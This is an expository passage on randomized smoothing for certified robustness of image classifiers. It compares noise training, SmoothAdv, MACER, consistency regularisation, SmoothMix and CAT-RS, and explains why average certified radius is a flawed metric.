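For smoothing, what matters is how often the network labels noisy copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore start from the sum of the log-probabilities of a correct vote,

$$\sum_i \log P\big(f(x_i+z)=y_i\big),$$

and show how noise training approximates maximising it. Gradient descent cannot work on this sum directly. Each vote is either right or wrong, and a tiny change in the weights usually changes no votes, so it gives no direction in which to improve.

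They first replace each all-or-nothing vote with the probability $F_{y_i}(x_i+z)$, which changes smoothly with the weights. The sum becomes $\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_z[F_{y_i}(x_i+z)]$. They then move the logarithm inside the average. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_{y_i}(x_i+z)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log F_{y_i}(x_i+z)\big].$$

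The right-hand side is minus the noise-training loss. Reducing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation to the original goal.

This makes the loss a reasonable choice, but the two sides can be far apart. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on half of an image's noisy copies and 0.01 on the other half, the left-hand side for that image is $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$ and the right-hand side is about $-2.31$. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the vote count does, so a network could lower its loss by becoming less confident on copies it still gets wrong, without gaining any votes. The original goal also differs from maximising the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius would work better.

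### Noise training and smoothing tested separately

In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of noise training from those of smoothing, and proved a theorem about which labellings of a training set noise training can fit. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the German traffic signs of GTSRB. For each dataset, they took networks of the same design, some trained with noise and some without, and smoothed them using 10,000 noisy copies of the input per prediction. They then measured accuracy on clean images and on images attacked with a 20-step version of PGD that Salman, Yang and colleagues had designed for smoothed classifiers.

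At zero noise, the networks trained with noise and those trained without it are the same. As the noise level rose, both lost clean accuracy, but the networks trained without noise collapsed at a lower noise level, just as the noise became large enough for smoothing to give useful protection against the attack.

Gao and colleagues also tested noise-trained networks without smoothing, so each network labelled an image in a single run. Under ordinary PGD attacks, these networks had similar accuracy to the smoothed ones, especially at low noise levels, and in some tests the two accuracy curves almost overlapped.

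A plausible reason is the shape of the boundary between classes. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the base classifier is exactly as robust as its smoothed version. Real boundaries are curved, so small pockets of error may lie closer to the image. Random noise rarely hits these pockets, but an attacker can find them.

The similar accuracies are weaker evidence than they look, because Gao and colleagues used a different attack on each kind of classifier, and stronger attacks might reduce one kind's accuracy more than the other's.

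### When noise training could hurt

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, asked whether noise training should help on every kind of data. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and write $h(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ belongs to class 1. The *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible error, returns class 1 wherever $h(x)\ge 1/2$. For training noise level $\sigma_t$ and smoothing noise level $\sigma_s$, they study the *excess risk*

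$$\Delta(\sigma_t,\sigma_s)=\text{clean error of } g_{\sigma_t,\sigma_s}-\text{clean error of the Bayes classifier}.$$

Noise training helps at a given $\sigma_s$ if some $\sigma_t>0$ gives lower excess risk than $\sigma_t=0$. The analysis covers only clean error, so it gives no direct result about certified accuracy.

Pal and Sulam assume that ordinary training finds the Bayes classifier for clean inputs and that noise training finds the Bayes classifier for noisy ones. They treat the noise-trained classifier as returning class 1 at any point where the average of $h$ around that point, weighted by the training noise, is at least one half.

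In Pal and Sulam's analysis, whether noise training helps depends on the *interference distance*, roughly how far apart the separate regions of class 1 lie. When the regions are far apart, noise training does harm. For example, class 1 might be a set of widely spaced balls in a space that otherwise belongs to class 0. Near the edge of a ball, much of the noise falls outside it, so averaging over the noise in training makes the base classifier assign the ball's outer rim to class 0. Smoothing then removes another rim. No other ball is close enough to add votes for class 1, so training on noise only increases errors. Pal and Sulam prove this for uniform noise whose reach is shorter than the gaps between the balls.

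Their one-dimensional example shows how training with noise can help when the regions are close together. The inputs are spread evenly from $-0.25$ to $0.25$. They all belong to class 1, except those in an interval of width 0.04 in the middle, which belong to class 0. The classifier also returns class 0 outside the range of the data. The smoothing noise is uniform from $-0.465$ to $0.465$.

- **Ordinary training:** The two class 1 regions have a total width of 0.46, while the smoothing window has a width of 0.93. Class 1 therefore gets at most 49.5% of the votes. The smoothed classifier returns class 0 everywhere, and its error is 92%.
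- **Noise training:** Training noise reaches 0.05 in either direction. At the centre of the gap, 60% of the surrounding points belong to class 1, so the noise-trained classifier fills in the gap. Class 1 now has a width of 0.5 and gets at least half the votes at every input. The smoothed classifier returns class 1 everywhere, and its error is 8%.

The improvement is large, but the better classifier still gives the same answer for every input. It does well because that answer is right for 92% of the data.

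Pal and Sulam then widen the gap beyond 0.05. Class 1 no longer has a majority around the centre, so noise training leaves the gap in place, and they conclude that it stops helping. That conclusion depends on a mistake in their formula for the noise-trained classifier. Bayes' rule weights each clean input that could have produced a noisy one by both how common the input is and how probable the noise is. Their formula weights inputs only by the probability of the noise, so it is correct only where the data are evenly spread across the range of the noise.

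The mistake matters at the ends of the range. A noisy input of 0.28 can only have come from a clean input between 0.23 and 0.25, all of which belong to class 1. The true Bayes classifier for noisy data therefore returns class 1 out to 0.3, where the formula gives class 0. With a gap of 0.06, correcting the mistake makes the smoothed classifier return class 1 for every input between $-0.24$ and $0.24$. Its error is 16%, compared with 88% after ordinary training. Noise training still helps here because it teaches the classifier what to return outside the range of the clean data.

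The basic finding still holds after the correction, because noise training still hurts with widely spaced balls in evenly spread data and still helps in the original example. But the theorems do not show that interference distance determines in general whether noise training helps or hurts. The harmful case uses the smallest distance between any two regions and the helpful case uses the largest, so neither case covers data with some regions close together and others far apart.

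Pal and Sulam also derive an upper bound on the excess risk that holds for data of any shape and grows with both noise levels. The bound subtracts from each region a rim at least as thick as the median length of the smoothing noise. For CIFAR-10 at $\sigma_s=0.5$, that length is about 28, while the largest ball that fits inside the space of valid images has a radius of 0.5. The bound therefore allows an excess risk of 100%, so it gives no information about image classifiers.

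### Imperfect learners and real images

Real training does not find the Bayes classifier, so Pal and Sulam extend their results in two ways. The first allows the network's score to differ from the ideal score by up to $\eta<0.5$ at every point. For balls separated by more than twice the reach of the noise, they prove that noise training raises both the lowest and the highest excess risk that such a learner could have. An individual network could still improve, since its excess risk might be near the top of the range without noise training and near the bottom of the range with it.

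The second extension takes the ideal excess risk and adds the probability that the learned and ideal classifiers disagree on a clean input. The sum is not a valid bound, because the smoothed classifier takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on noisy inputs. Two base classifiers can agree on every clean image and still produce very different smoothed classifiers, much as ordinary and noise-trained networks do on CIFAR-10.

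In simulations, Pal and Sulam placed discs of radius 10 at random in a 100-by-100 square and varied the minimum gap between them. With gaps of at least 3, noise training did not help at any smoothing noise level they tried. With smaller gaps, it began to help as the smoothing noise increased.

Pal and Sulam then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1 and smoothed each network at several levels. Training with some noise always gave a lower clean error than training with none. They read this as a sign that classes in real image data lie close together, although they note that this does not follow from their theory.

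A simpler explanation is that a real network trained on clean images has learned nothing reliable about images with noise 28 units long, so noise training would be expected to help it whatever the distance between the classes. In the theory, by contrast, the classifier trained on clean data has a definite label for every point, including points where no clean data occur. Nobody has measured interference distance on real image data, and Pal and Sulam say it is unclear how to do so efficiently.

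### Whether the two noise levels should match

A mismatch between the training and smoothing noise levels can change how many images the classifier gets right and how large their certified radii are. The certificates remain valid because the formula for the radius does not include the training noise level.

In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier at the same noise level they used for smoothing. In a separate test, they held the smoothing noise level at 0.5 and varied the training noise level. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two levels differed, and training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much.

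Hase (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, kept the training noise at 0.5 and varied the smoothing noise. Less smoothing noise gave higher accuracy but smaller radii, which is the familiar trade-off. One trained network can therefore be used at several smoothing noise levels, though this alone does not show that it performs as well at each level as a network trained for that level.

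Unlike Cohen and colleagues, Pal and Sulam found that the training noise level with the lowest clean error often differed from the smoothing noise level on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They cite three earlier papers with the same finding.

The two findings concern different quantities. A clean prediction is correct if the right class gets the most votes, but certifying a radius of 1.0 at $\sigma_s=0.5$ requires that class to get 97.7% of them. The training noise level that gets the most images past the first threshold may not get the most past the second, so mismatched levels could be best for clean accuracy while matched levels are best at large radii.

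This does not remove the disagreement entirely, because certified accuracy at radius zero is essentially clean accuracy. If Cohen and colleagues' result holds at every radius, it conflicts with Pal and Sulam's at radius zero. Chance or differences in the networks could explain the conflict. Pal and Sulam measured CIFAR-10 error on 4,000 test images, so an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If several training noise levels perform almost equally well, small random differences can decide which comes out best.

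The distance between clean and noisy images does not settle the question either. On CIFAR-10, noise at $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 27.7 and noise at $\sigma=0.55$ about 30.5, and the two ranges of lengths barely overlap. A network that failed on every noise length missing from its training would therefore fail on nearly all inputs if it were trained at one of these levels and tested at the other. Networks evidently carry over what they learn to nearby noise levels, but how far this extends can only be found by experiment.

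Training with the same noise level used for smoothing is a sensible default for certified accuracy, but the evidence for it comes from a single smoothing noise level. For clean accuracy, it makes more sense to tune the training noise level separately on held-out images.

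## Training objectives that aim for a larger certified radius

The noise-training loss only loosely tracks the certified radius. If the base classifier labels 55% of an image's noisy copies correctly, the image counts as correct, but its radius is only $0.13\sigma$, compared with $3.09\sigma$ at 99.9%. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several losses that aim more directly for large radii. These losses change only how the base classifier is trained, so the certificates remain valid.

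### SmoothAdv

In 2019, Salman and colleagues adapted adversarial training to smoothing. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches for a perturbation that makes the smoothed classifier misclassify an image, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

Like noise training, SmoothAdv replaces each vote with the correct class's probability $F_y$ to get a usable gradient. It looks for

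$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; -\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_y(x'+z)\big].$$

Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar attack with the logarithm inside the average, $\mathbb{E}_z[-\log F_y(x'+z)]$, and found it ineffective. A hypothetical two-class example shows why the order matters. One perturbation lowers the correct class's probability to 0.4 on every noisy copy, so every copy is misclassified. Another leaves it at 0.9 on 80% of the copies and cuts it to 0.0001 on the rest, so the correct class still gets 80% of the votes. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 0.33 for the second, so it selects the one that changes the prediction. With the logarithm inside, the values are 0.92 and 1.93, so the attack selects the second perturbation because of the large losses on a minority of copies, even though the prediction stays the same.

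Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so SmoothAdv estimates the gradient from $m$ draws:

$$\nabla_{x'}\Big(-\log\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}F_y(x'+z_j)\Big).$$

This derivative weights each noisy copy in proportion to its current $F_y$, so the attack depends mostly on copies for which the network still favours the correct class and little on those it already misclassifies. The estimate is biased, but it approaches the true gradient as $m$ grows. Salman and colleagues also tried an unbiased estimate that needs only the network's outputs, but the resulting attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

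Each training update has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors for each image and keep them for the whole update.
2. Starting from the clean image, take $T$ steps of PGD along the sampled gradient, keeping the perturbation within L2 distance $\varepsilon$.
3. Add the same $m$ noise vectors to the perturbed image and keep the original label.
4. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss on these noisy images.

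Every attack step and the final update require a gradient for each of the $m$ copies, so each image takes about $m(T+1)$ gradient computations. With $m=8$ and $T=10$, this is 88, compared with one for basic noise training. Salman and colleagues report CIFAR-10 training times of a few hours to a few days on one graphics card, depending on $m$ and $T$.

With one noise draw per image ($m=1$), the order of the logarithm and the average makes no difference, and SmoothAdv is an ordinary PGD attack on a single noisy copy. Salman and colleagues used $m=1$ for all their ImageNet networks, so that order cannot explain those results. In a CIFAR-10 test with $m=1$, attacking the noisy image, as SmoothAdv does, still gave higher certified accuracy than attacking the clean image and adding noise afterwards. More draws tended to raise certified accuracy further. A larger $\varepsilon$ raised it at large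 radii and lowered it at small ones.

The best SmoothAdv networks increased certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Salman and colleagues used test results to choose the best network for each radius from a grid of 640 settings, which favours their method. But with 10,000 test images, this selection might add a point or two, far less than the 15 and 16 points gained.

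They also attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and found that their accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv classifiers. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so SmoothAdv made the classifiers more robust rather than just making existing robustness easier to certify.

### MACER

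*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) puts the certified radius into the loss, so training needs no attack. A smoothed classifier fails to certify an image at a chosen radius if it gives the wrong label, or the right label with too small a radius, and MACER's loss has a term for each of these errors.

For every training image, the method runs the network on $m$ noisy copies and averages the output probabilities. Let $\bar F_y$ be the average for the correct class and $\bar F_b$ the average for the strongest wrong class. The loss is

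$$-\log \bar F_y \;+\; \frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\,\max\{\gamma-\xi,\,0\}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\bar F_y>\bar F_b], \qquad \xi=\Phi^{-1}(\bar F_y)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar F_b).$$

The quantity $\sigma\xi/2$ is Cohen and colleagues' certified radius with average probabilities in place of vote shares. The second term rewards a larger radius, but only on images that the averaged network already labels correctly. Raising this term's weight, $\lambda$, lowers clean accuracy and increases certified accuracy at large radii. With $m=1$ and $\lambda=0$, MACER reduces to noise training.

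A class's average probability can differ greatly from its share of the votes. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, that class wins every vote, but putting the average probability into the formula gives a radius of only $0.25\sigma$. Zhai and colleagues reduce this error by multiplying the network's scores by 16 before converting them to probabilities for the radius term. Odds of 60 to 40 then become about 657 to 1, so the average probability is close to the vote share of 1.

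The other difficulty is that $\Phi^{-1}$ is extremely steep near 0 and 1, which can make the gradient enormous. MACER keeps the gradient bounded by no longer rewarding a larger radius for an image once $\xi$ reaches $\gamma$. With the usual $\gamma=8$, this happens at a radius of $4\sigma$. CERTIFY can return at most $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 copies, so the loss rewards a larger radius throughout the range that can be certified.

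Zhai and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$. Noise training took 1.3 hours, MACER 61.6 hours and SmoothAdv 82.9 hours. One pass through the training images took 16 times as long with MACER as with noise training, as expected with $m=16$, and 63 times as long with SmoothAdv. MACER's total is high because they trained it for 440 passes instead of 150. They report that 150 passes, which take about 21 hours, gave results comparable to SmoothAdv's. On ImageNet, with $m=2$, MACER took 118 hours and SmoothAdv 193.

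*MACER* also made the *average certified radius* (ACR) a standard measure. ACR is the mean certified radius over the test images, with misclassified images counting as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Zhai and colleagues wanted a single number because two such curves often cross, making it unclear which classifier is better.

### Consistency regularisation

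A simpler approach starts from the fact that an image has the largest possible radius if the network gives the same answer on all its noisy copies. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a penalty for disagreement to the noise-training loss:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x+z_j),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x+z_j),\,\bar F(x)\big)\Big).$$

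Here CE is cross-entropy and $\bar F(x)$ is the network's average output over the $m$ copies, where $m = 2$ is enough. For each image, the method draws the noise, runs the network on the copies and penalises each output for differing from the average.

The penalty is lower when predictions are confident as well as when they agree. For example, with two classes and two noisy copies of an input, if the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the penalty before weighting is 0.73. It falls to 0.61 if both probabilities are 0.7, and to 0.20 if both are 0.95. Jeong and Shin also tried penalising disagreement alone. With a large weight, this often pushed the predictions towards equal probabilities for every class, which agree perfectly but don't distinguish the classes.

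Unlike MACER, Jeong and Shin's method does not treat average probabilities as votes. They argue that this gives the network more freedom, because a moderate preference for the right class wins every vote if it is steady across noisy copies of the input. On a sample MNIST image, their network gave lower and more consistent confidences than the alternatives.

The method takes little compute because it needs no adversarial attack and only two noisy copies of each input. Jeong and Shin compared training times on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$. These times are not comparable with those of Zhai and colleagues, who used different hardware and a different noise level.

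| Method | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 4.6 hours | 2.9 GB |
| Consistency regularisation | 8.7 hours | 2.9 GB |
| MACER | 14.1 hours | 9.4 GB |
| SmoothAdv | 23.1 hours | 3.0 GB |

It also has only one important setting, $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 lowered clean accuracy from 64.8% to 59.0% and increased certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 16.1% to 21.0%. The same $\lambda=20$ worked well on two other network designs, whereas SmoothAdv's best settings for one design did not carry over to others.

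However, the penalty doesn't use the correct label, so when the network misclassifies an image, the penalty can make it more consistent in that mistake. Jeong and Shin found that on MNIST, with a large enough $\lambda$, the smoothed classifier often had the maximum radius on every input even when its accuracy had fallen to chance.

### SmoothMix and CAT-RS

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) focuses on points near an image where the smoothed classifier confidently predicts a different class. Such points can keep the image's certified radius smaller than it could be. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, the strongest wrong class averaged 24% of the votes on clean test images and 82% after an attack of L2 length 5, which is more than the correct class averaged on clean images.

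SmoothMix finds these points with SmoothAdv's sampled gradient, but without a fixed limit on distance. It takes $T$ steps from the image $x$ to reach a point $\tilde x$, and then trains on a mixture of the two:

$$x^{\text{mix}}=(1-\rho)x+\rho\tilde x,\qquad y^{\text{mix}}=(1-\rho)\bar F(x)+\rho\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{C}.$$

The mixing weight $\rho$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\mathbf{1}/C$ gives every class the same probability. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on a CIFAR-10 image. Halfway to $\tilde x$, the target for "dog" is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$. The network learns to become gradually less confident as the image moves toward $\tilde x$. The method adds Gaussian noise to the mixed image and combines the cross-entropy loss on that image with the usual noise-training loss. Capping $\rho$ at 0.5 avoids training on $\tilde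 x$ itself, which may still look like the original class.

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, treat easy and hard images differently. Their method, CAT-RS, estimates how hard an image is from the share $\hat p$ of its $M$ noisy copies that the network labels correctly, usually with $M=4$. It then draws a random number $K$ from the binomial distribution with $M$ trials and success probability $\hat p$, and computes

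$$L_{\text{low}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{\max(K,1)}\ell_{(i)},$$

where $\ell_{(1)}\le\dots\le\ell_{(M)}$ are the losses on the copies in increasing order. On a hard image, $K$ is usually small, so the network trains only on the easiest copies. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that some noisy copies are too corrupted to classify, and that forcing the network to fit them would make it memorise noise.

For easy images, random noise rarely produces a mistake that the network can learn from. CAT-RS therefore searches near each noise vector for a worse one:

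$$L_{\text{high}}=\max_j\;\max_{\|z_j^*-z_j\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x+z_j^*),\,\hat y\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's output is from the target $\hat y$. The target comes from a second network that has already gone through noise training. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{low}}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[K=M]\,L_{\text{high}}.$$

With $M=4$, an image whose copies are all correct always gets the worst-case term. The chance is 32% with three correct copies and 6% with two. According to Jeong, Kim and Shin, CAT-RS takes about as much compute to train as SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, since all three methods run an attack during training.

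### Certified accuracy by training method

Researchers at ETH Zurich compared these methods on CIFAR-10 in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. They used the original trained networks where available and retrained the others with the published settings. Each column of the table uses one noise level for both training and smoothing.

| Method | $\sigma=0.5$, radius 0 | $\sigma=0.5$, radius 1.0 | $\sigma=1.0$, radius 0 | $\sigma=1.0$, radius 2.0 |
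|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 68.7% | 23.7% | 51.5% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 34.0% | 39.5% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 33.7% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Consistency regularisation | 64.1% | 35.9% | 45.7% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 37.6% | 42.4% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 38.5% | 43.2% | 19.3% |

Compared with noise training, every other method certifies more images at the large radius but labels fewer correctly at radius 0. At $\sigma=0.5$, SmoothAdv is slightly ahead of noise training at radius 0.25, and all the newer methods are ahead of noise training at radius 0.5. CAT-RS certifies the most images at both large radii, but the newer methods are much closer to one another than to noise training.

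How much clean accuracy SmoothAdv loses depends on the baseline. Another CIFAR-10 table in the same study lists noise training at $\sigma=0.5$ with 65.7% clean accuracy and 22.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 68.7% and 23.7% above. SmoothAdv loses 0.4 points of clean accuracy against the lower baseline and 3.4 points against the higher one.

The two tables probably differ because of the number of noise draws per image. The lower figures match those in earlier papers, while the ETH Zurich researchers say they used four draws for their own noise training. The tables agree at the other noise levels, so one row may contain an older result.

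The same issue affects the earlier papers. At $\sigma=0.25$, Jeong, Kim and Shin report clean accuracies of 76.6% for noise training and 76.3% for CAT-RS. The extra robustness therefore comes with a loss of only 0.3 points of clean accuracy against their baseline, but five points against the ETH Zurich baseline, which reaches 81.3%.

### The case against average certified radius

ACR became the main evidence of progress in this field. The ETH Zurich researchers reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten presented a customised network and claimed the best results so far, and seven of these based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

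Their first objection is that a useless classifier can have as large an ACR as one likes. Suppose a classifier gives every input the same label, the most common one in a dataset with $C$ classes. It is right on at least $1/C$ of the images, and every noisy copy of those images gets the same vote. With $N$ copies per image and failure probability $\alpha$, its ACR is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{C}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big),$$

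which grows without limit as $N$ increases. The growth is very slow, so this matters less in practice than it may seem. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=1.0$ and the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38, compared with 0.534 for noise training. To match the 0.815 of CAT-RS, it would need more than $10^{16}$ copies per image.

With fewer classes, the problem arises at ordinary sample sizes. One example, with two equally common classes, $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, is a constant classifier compared with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

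| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR, even though it is wrong on half the images and the other classifier is right on all of them.

This happens because the radius is very sensitive to $p_A$ near 1. At $\sigma=1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to about 3.1. That adds slightly more to ACR than bringing a misclassified image up to $p_A=0.76$. Raising the correct class's share from 10% to 40% adds nothing to ACR, because the image still has no certified radius. A face-recognition system could therefore have a high ACR while consistently failing on certain faces.

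None of the training methods maximises ACR directly, so the researchers checked whether training had shifted towards easy images. They call an image easy if the correct class gets more than half the votes and hard if it gets less. On networks trained at $\sigma=0.5$, they measured the length of the gradient from each kind of image as a rough guide to its influence on training. The easy-to-hard ratio of gradient lengths was 0.45 for noise training, 0.78 for consistency regularisation, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS. All the newer methods also left more images for which the correct class got almost no votes.

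The gradient ratios support the criticism but do not by themselves explain the differences in ACR. Consistency regularisation has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR (0.72 against 0.68). The ratios also describe only trained networks, and the balance may have been different earlier in training.

The ETH Zurich researchers then tried to reach a high ACR by deliberately favouring easy images. Their recipe starts with noise training and makes three changes:

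1. **Discarding:** After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, remove every image whose correct-class share is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5.
2. **Reweighting:** Sample the remaining images more often if their estimated radius is larger.
3. **Adversarial noise:** If the network labels a noisy copy correctly, search for noise of the same length that makes it fail, and train on that instead.

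At $\sigma=0.5$, the recipe discards 20% of the training images and reaches an ACR of 0.760, against 0.757 for CAT-RS. At $\sigma=1.0$, it discards 42% and reaches 0.844, against 0.815. Over three runs, the ACR at $\sigma=0.5$ averaged 0.759 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the lead there is very small, but the lead at $\sigma=1.0$ is clear. On ImageNet, the recipe comes close to the best earlier ACR at each noise level but does not beat it.

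The researchers also tested the changes separately. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$.

| Changes to noise training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | 0.627 | 68.4% | 29.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.662 | 68.1% | 31.7% |
| Adversarial noise | 0.701 | 63.4% | 34.5% |
| Reweighting and adversarial noise | 0.741 | 56.1% | 38.6% |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3% | 38.9% |

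Adversarial noise contributes more than discarding, and it resembles the worst-case search in CAT-RS, so the recipe's results are not evidence that discarding hard images is enough to match years of research. The effect of discarding on clean accuracy varies. Adding it to the other two changes raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points. On its own, it left clean accuracy about level with the 68.7% baseline and above the 65.7% one, though at $\sigma=1.0$ it lowered it by 4.7 points.

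The experiment shows that a method can reach the top ACR on CIFAR-10 while ignoring a large share of the training data. A high ACR is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is robust across the full range of images.

### Gains at large radii

The improvements in certified accuracy hold despite the flaws in ACR. At $\sigma=0.5$, CAT-RS certifies 38.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 1.0, while noise training certifies 23.7%. Each certified image is classified correctly and has the same guarantee as under noise training, regardless of how the training weighted it. The ETH Zurich researchers accept that the field has made real progress at large radii, where their own method also improves accuracy.

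The better training method depends on the size of the perturbations a user expects. Noise training at $\sigma=0.5$ protects more images when perturbations are very small, but CAT-RS protects about 15 more images in every hundred when they can reach a length of 1.0. ACR adds the gains at large radii to the losses at small ones, so it doesn't show which method is better for a given perturbation size.

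ACR can still be useful when the classifier stays the same. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, derives how much a smoothed classifier's ACR falls when certification uses fewer noisy copies. ACR's bias towards easy images matters less here because the calculation does not rank training methods.

### Measures that could replace it

When the certification settings are fixed, the ETH Zurich researchers recommend choosing a radius and then reporting a method's best certified accuracy at that radius across all noise levels. Their CIFAR-10 results allow this comparison for $\sigma=0.25$, 0.5 and 1.0.

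| Radius | Best noise-trained network | Best CAT-RS network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% |

On this measure, noise training does best only at the smallest radii, and CAT-RS is already ahead at a radius of 0.25. But each column combines results from networks trained at different noise levels, so no single network achieves all its figures.

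The researchers therefore also suggest letting the noise level vary with the input. Sun, Mao and Vechev, who also worked on the ACR study, do this with two smoothed classifiers in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). One chooses a noise level for the image and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. The other classifies the image using that noise level and certifies its prediction in the usual way. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system, with the two certificates' failure probabilities added together.

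On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods that vary the noise. It takes about 60% more computation at test time than standard smoothing.

When the number of noisy copies may change, the ETH Zurich researchers recommend publishing the distribution of $p_A$, estimated with a large sample such as 100,000 copies per image. This distribution shows the share of test images that reach each level of $p_A$ for the correct class. Readers can then calculate the expected certified accuracy for a smaller sample without running the network again.

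Certifying a radius of 0.5 at $\sigma=1.0$ with only 100 copies and $\alpha=0.01$ requires a $p_A$ of about 0.81. The network trained with this recipe reaches that value on 31.6% of test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, its expected certified accuracy is 36.5%.

The distribution also gives a strict test for comparing two training methods at a given noise level. For every threshold from 0.5 to 1, the better network must have at least as many images with $p_A$ above that threshold. CAT-RS passes this test against SmoothMix at $\sigma=0.5$ and 1.0. No method passes it against noise training, because noise training has the most images above each threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65 at all three noise levels.

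## Why smoothing lowers clean accuracy

Noise training gives higher clean accuracy than the methods designed for large radii, but much lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. The figures below for smoothed classifiers come from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. The figures for ordinary networks come from *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021), which tested networks supplied by Cohen and colleagues.

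| Noise level | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | about 90% | 78% (median class) |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 57.2% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 43.6% |

Mohapatra and colleagues report accuracy by class, not overall. Their CIFAR-10 quartiles imply an average between about 88% and 91%. On ImageNet, accuracy varies too much between classes to estimate the average precisely, so the table gives the median class's accuracy.

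Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore drops by roughly 9, 21 and 38 points at the three noise levels. Imperfect training causes some of this drop. Cohen and colleagues reached only 77%, 66% and 47%, probably because they used fewer noise draws per image. With a pretrained denoiser in front of the classifier, accuracy at $\sigma=0.25$ reaches 86.6%, so noise at that level preserves most of the information needed to recognise the class.

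### The noise and the vote

At $\sigma=0.5$, the standard deviation of the noise is half the range from black to white, and at $\sigma=1.0$ it is the whole range. Noise this strong can hide the features that distinguish one class from another. The majority vote can also be wrong for an image even if the base classifier labels some of its noisy copies correctly.

To separate the two effects, suppose the only images are a cat at $-1$, a dog at 0 and another cat at 1, all equally common. A perfectly noise-trained base classifier gives every noisy point its most probable class, so it returns "dog" only in a region around 0. This region disappears once the noise is large enough.

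- **Up to $\sigma=0.66$:** More than half of the dog's noisy copies fall in the dog region, and the smoothed classifier labels all three images correctly.
- **From 0.66 to 0.85:** The dog region still exists, but most of the dog's noisy copies fall outside it, so "cat" wins the vote.
- **Above 0.85:** A noisy point is more likely to have come from a cat than from the dog wherever it lies, so the base classifier never returns "dog".

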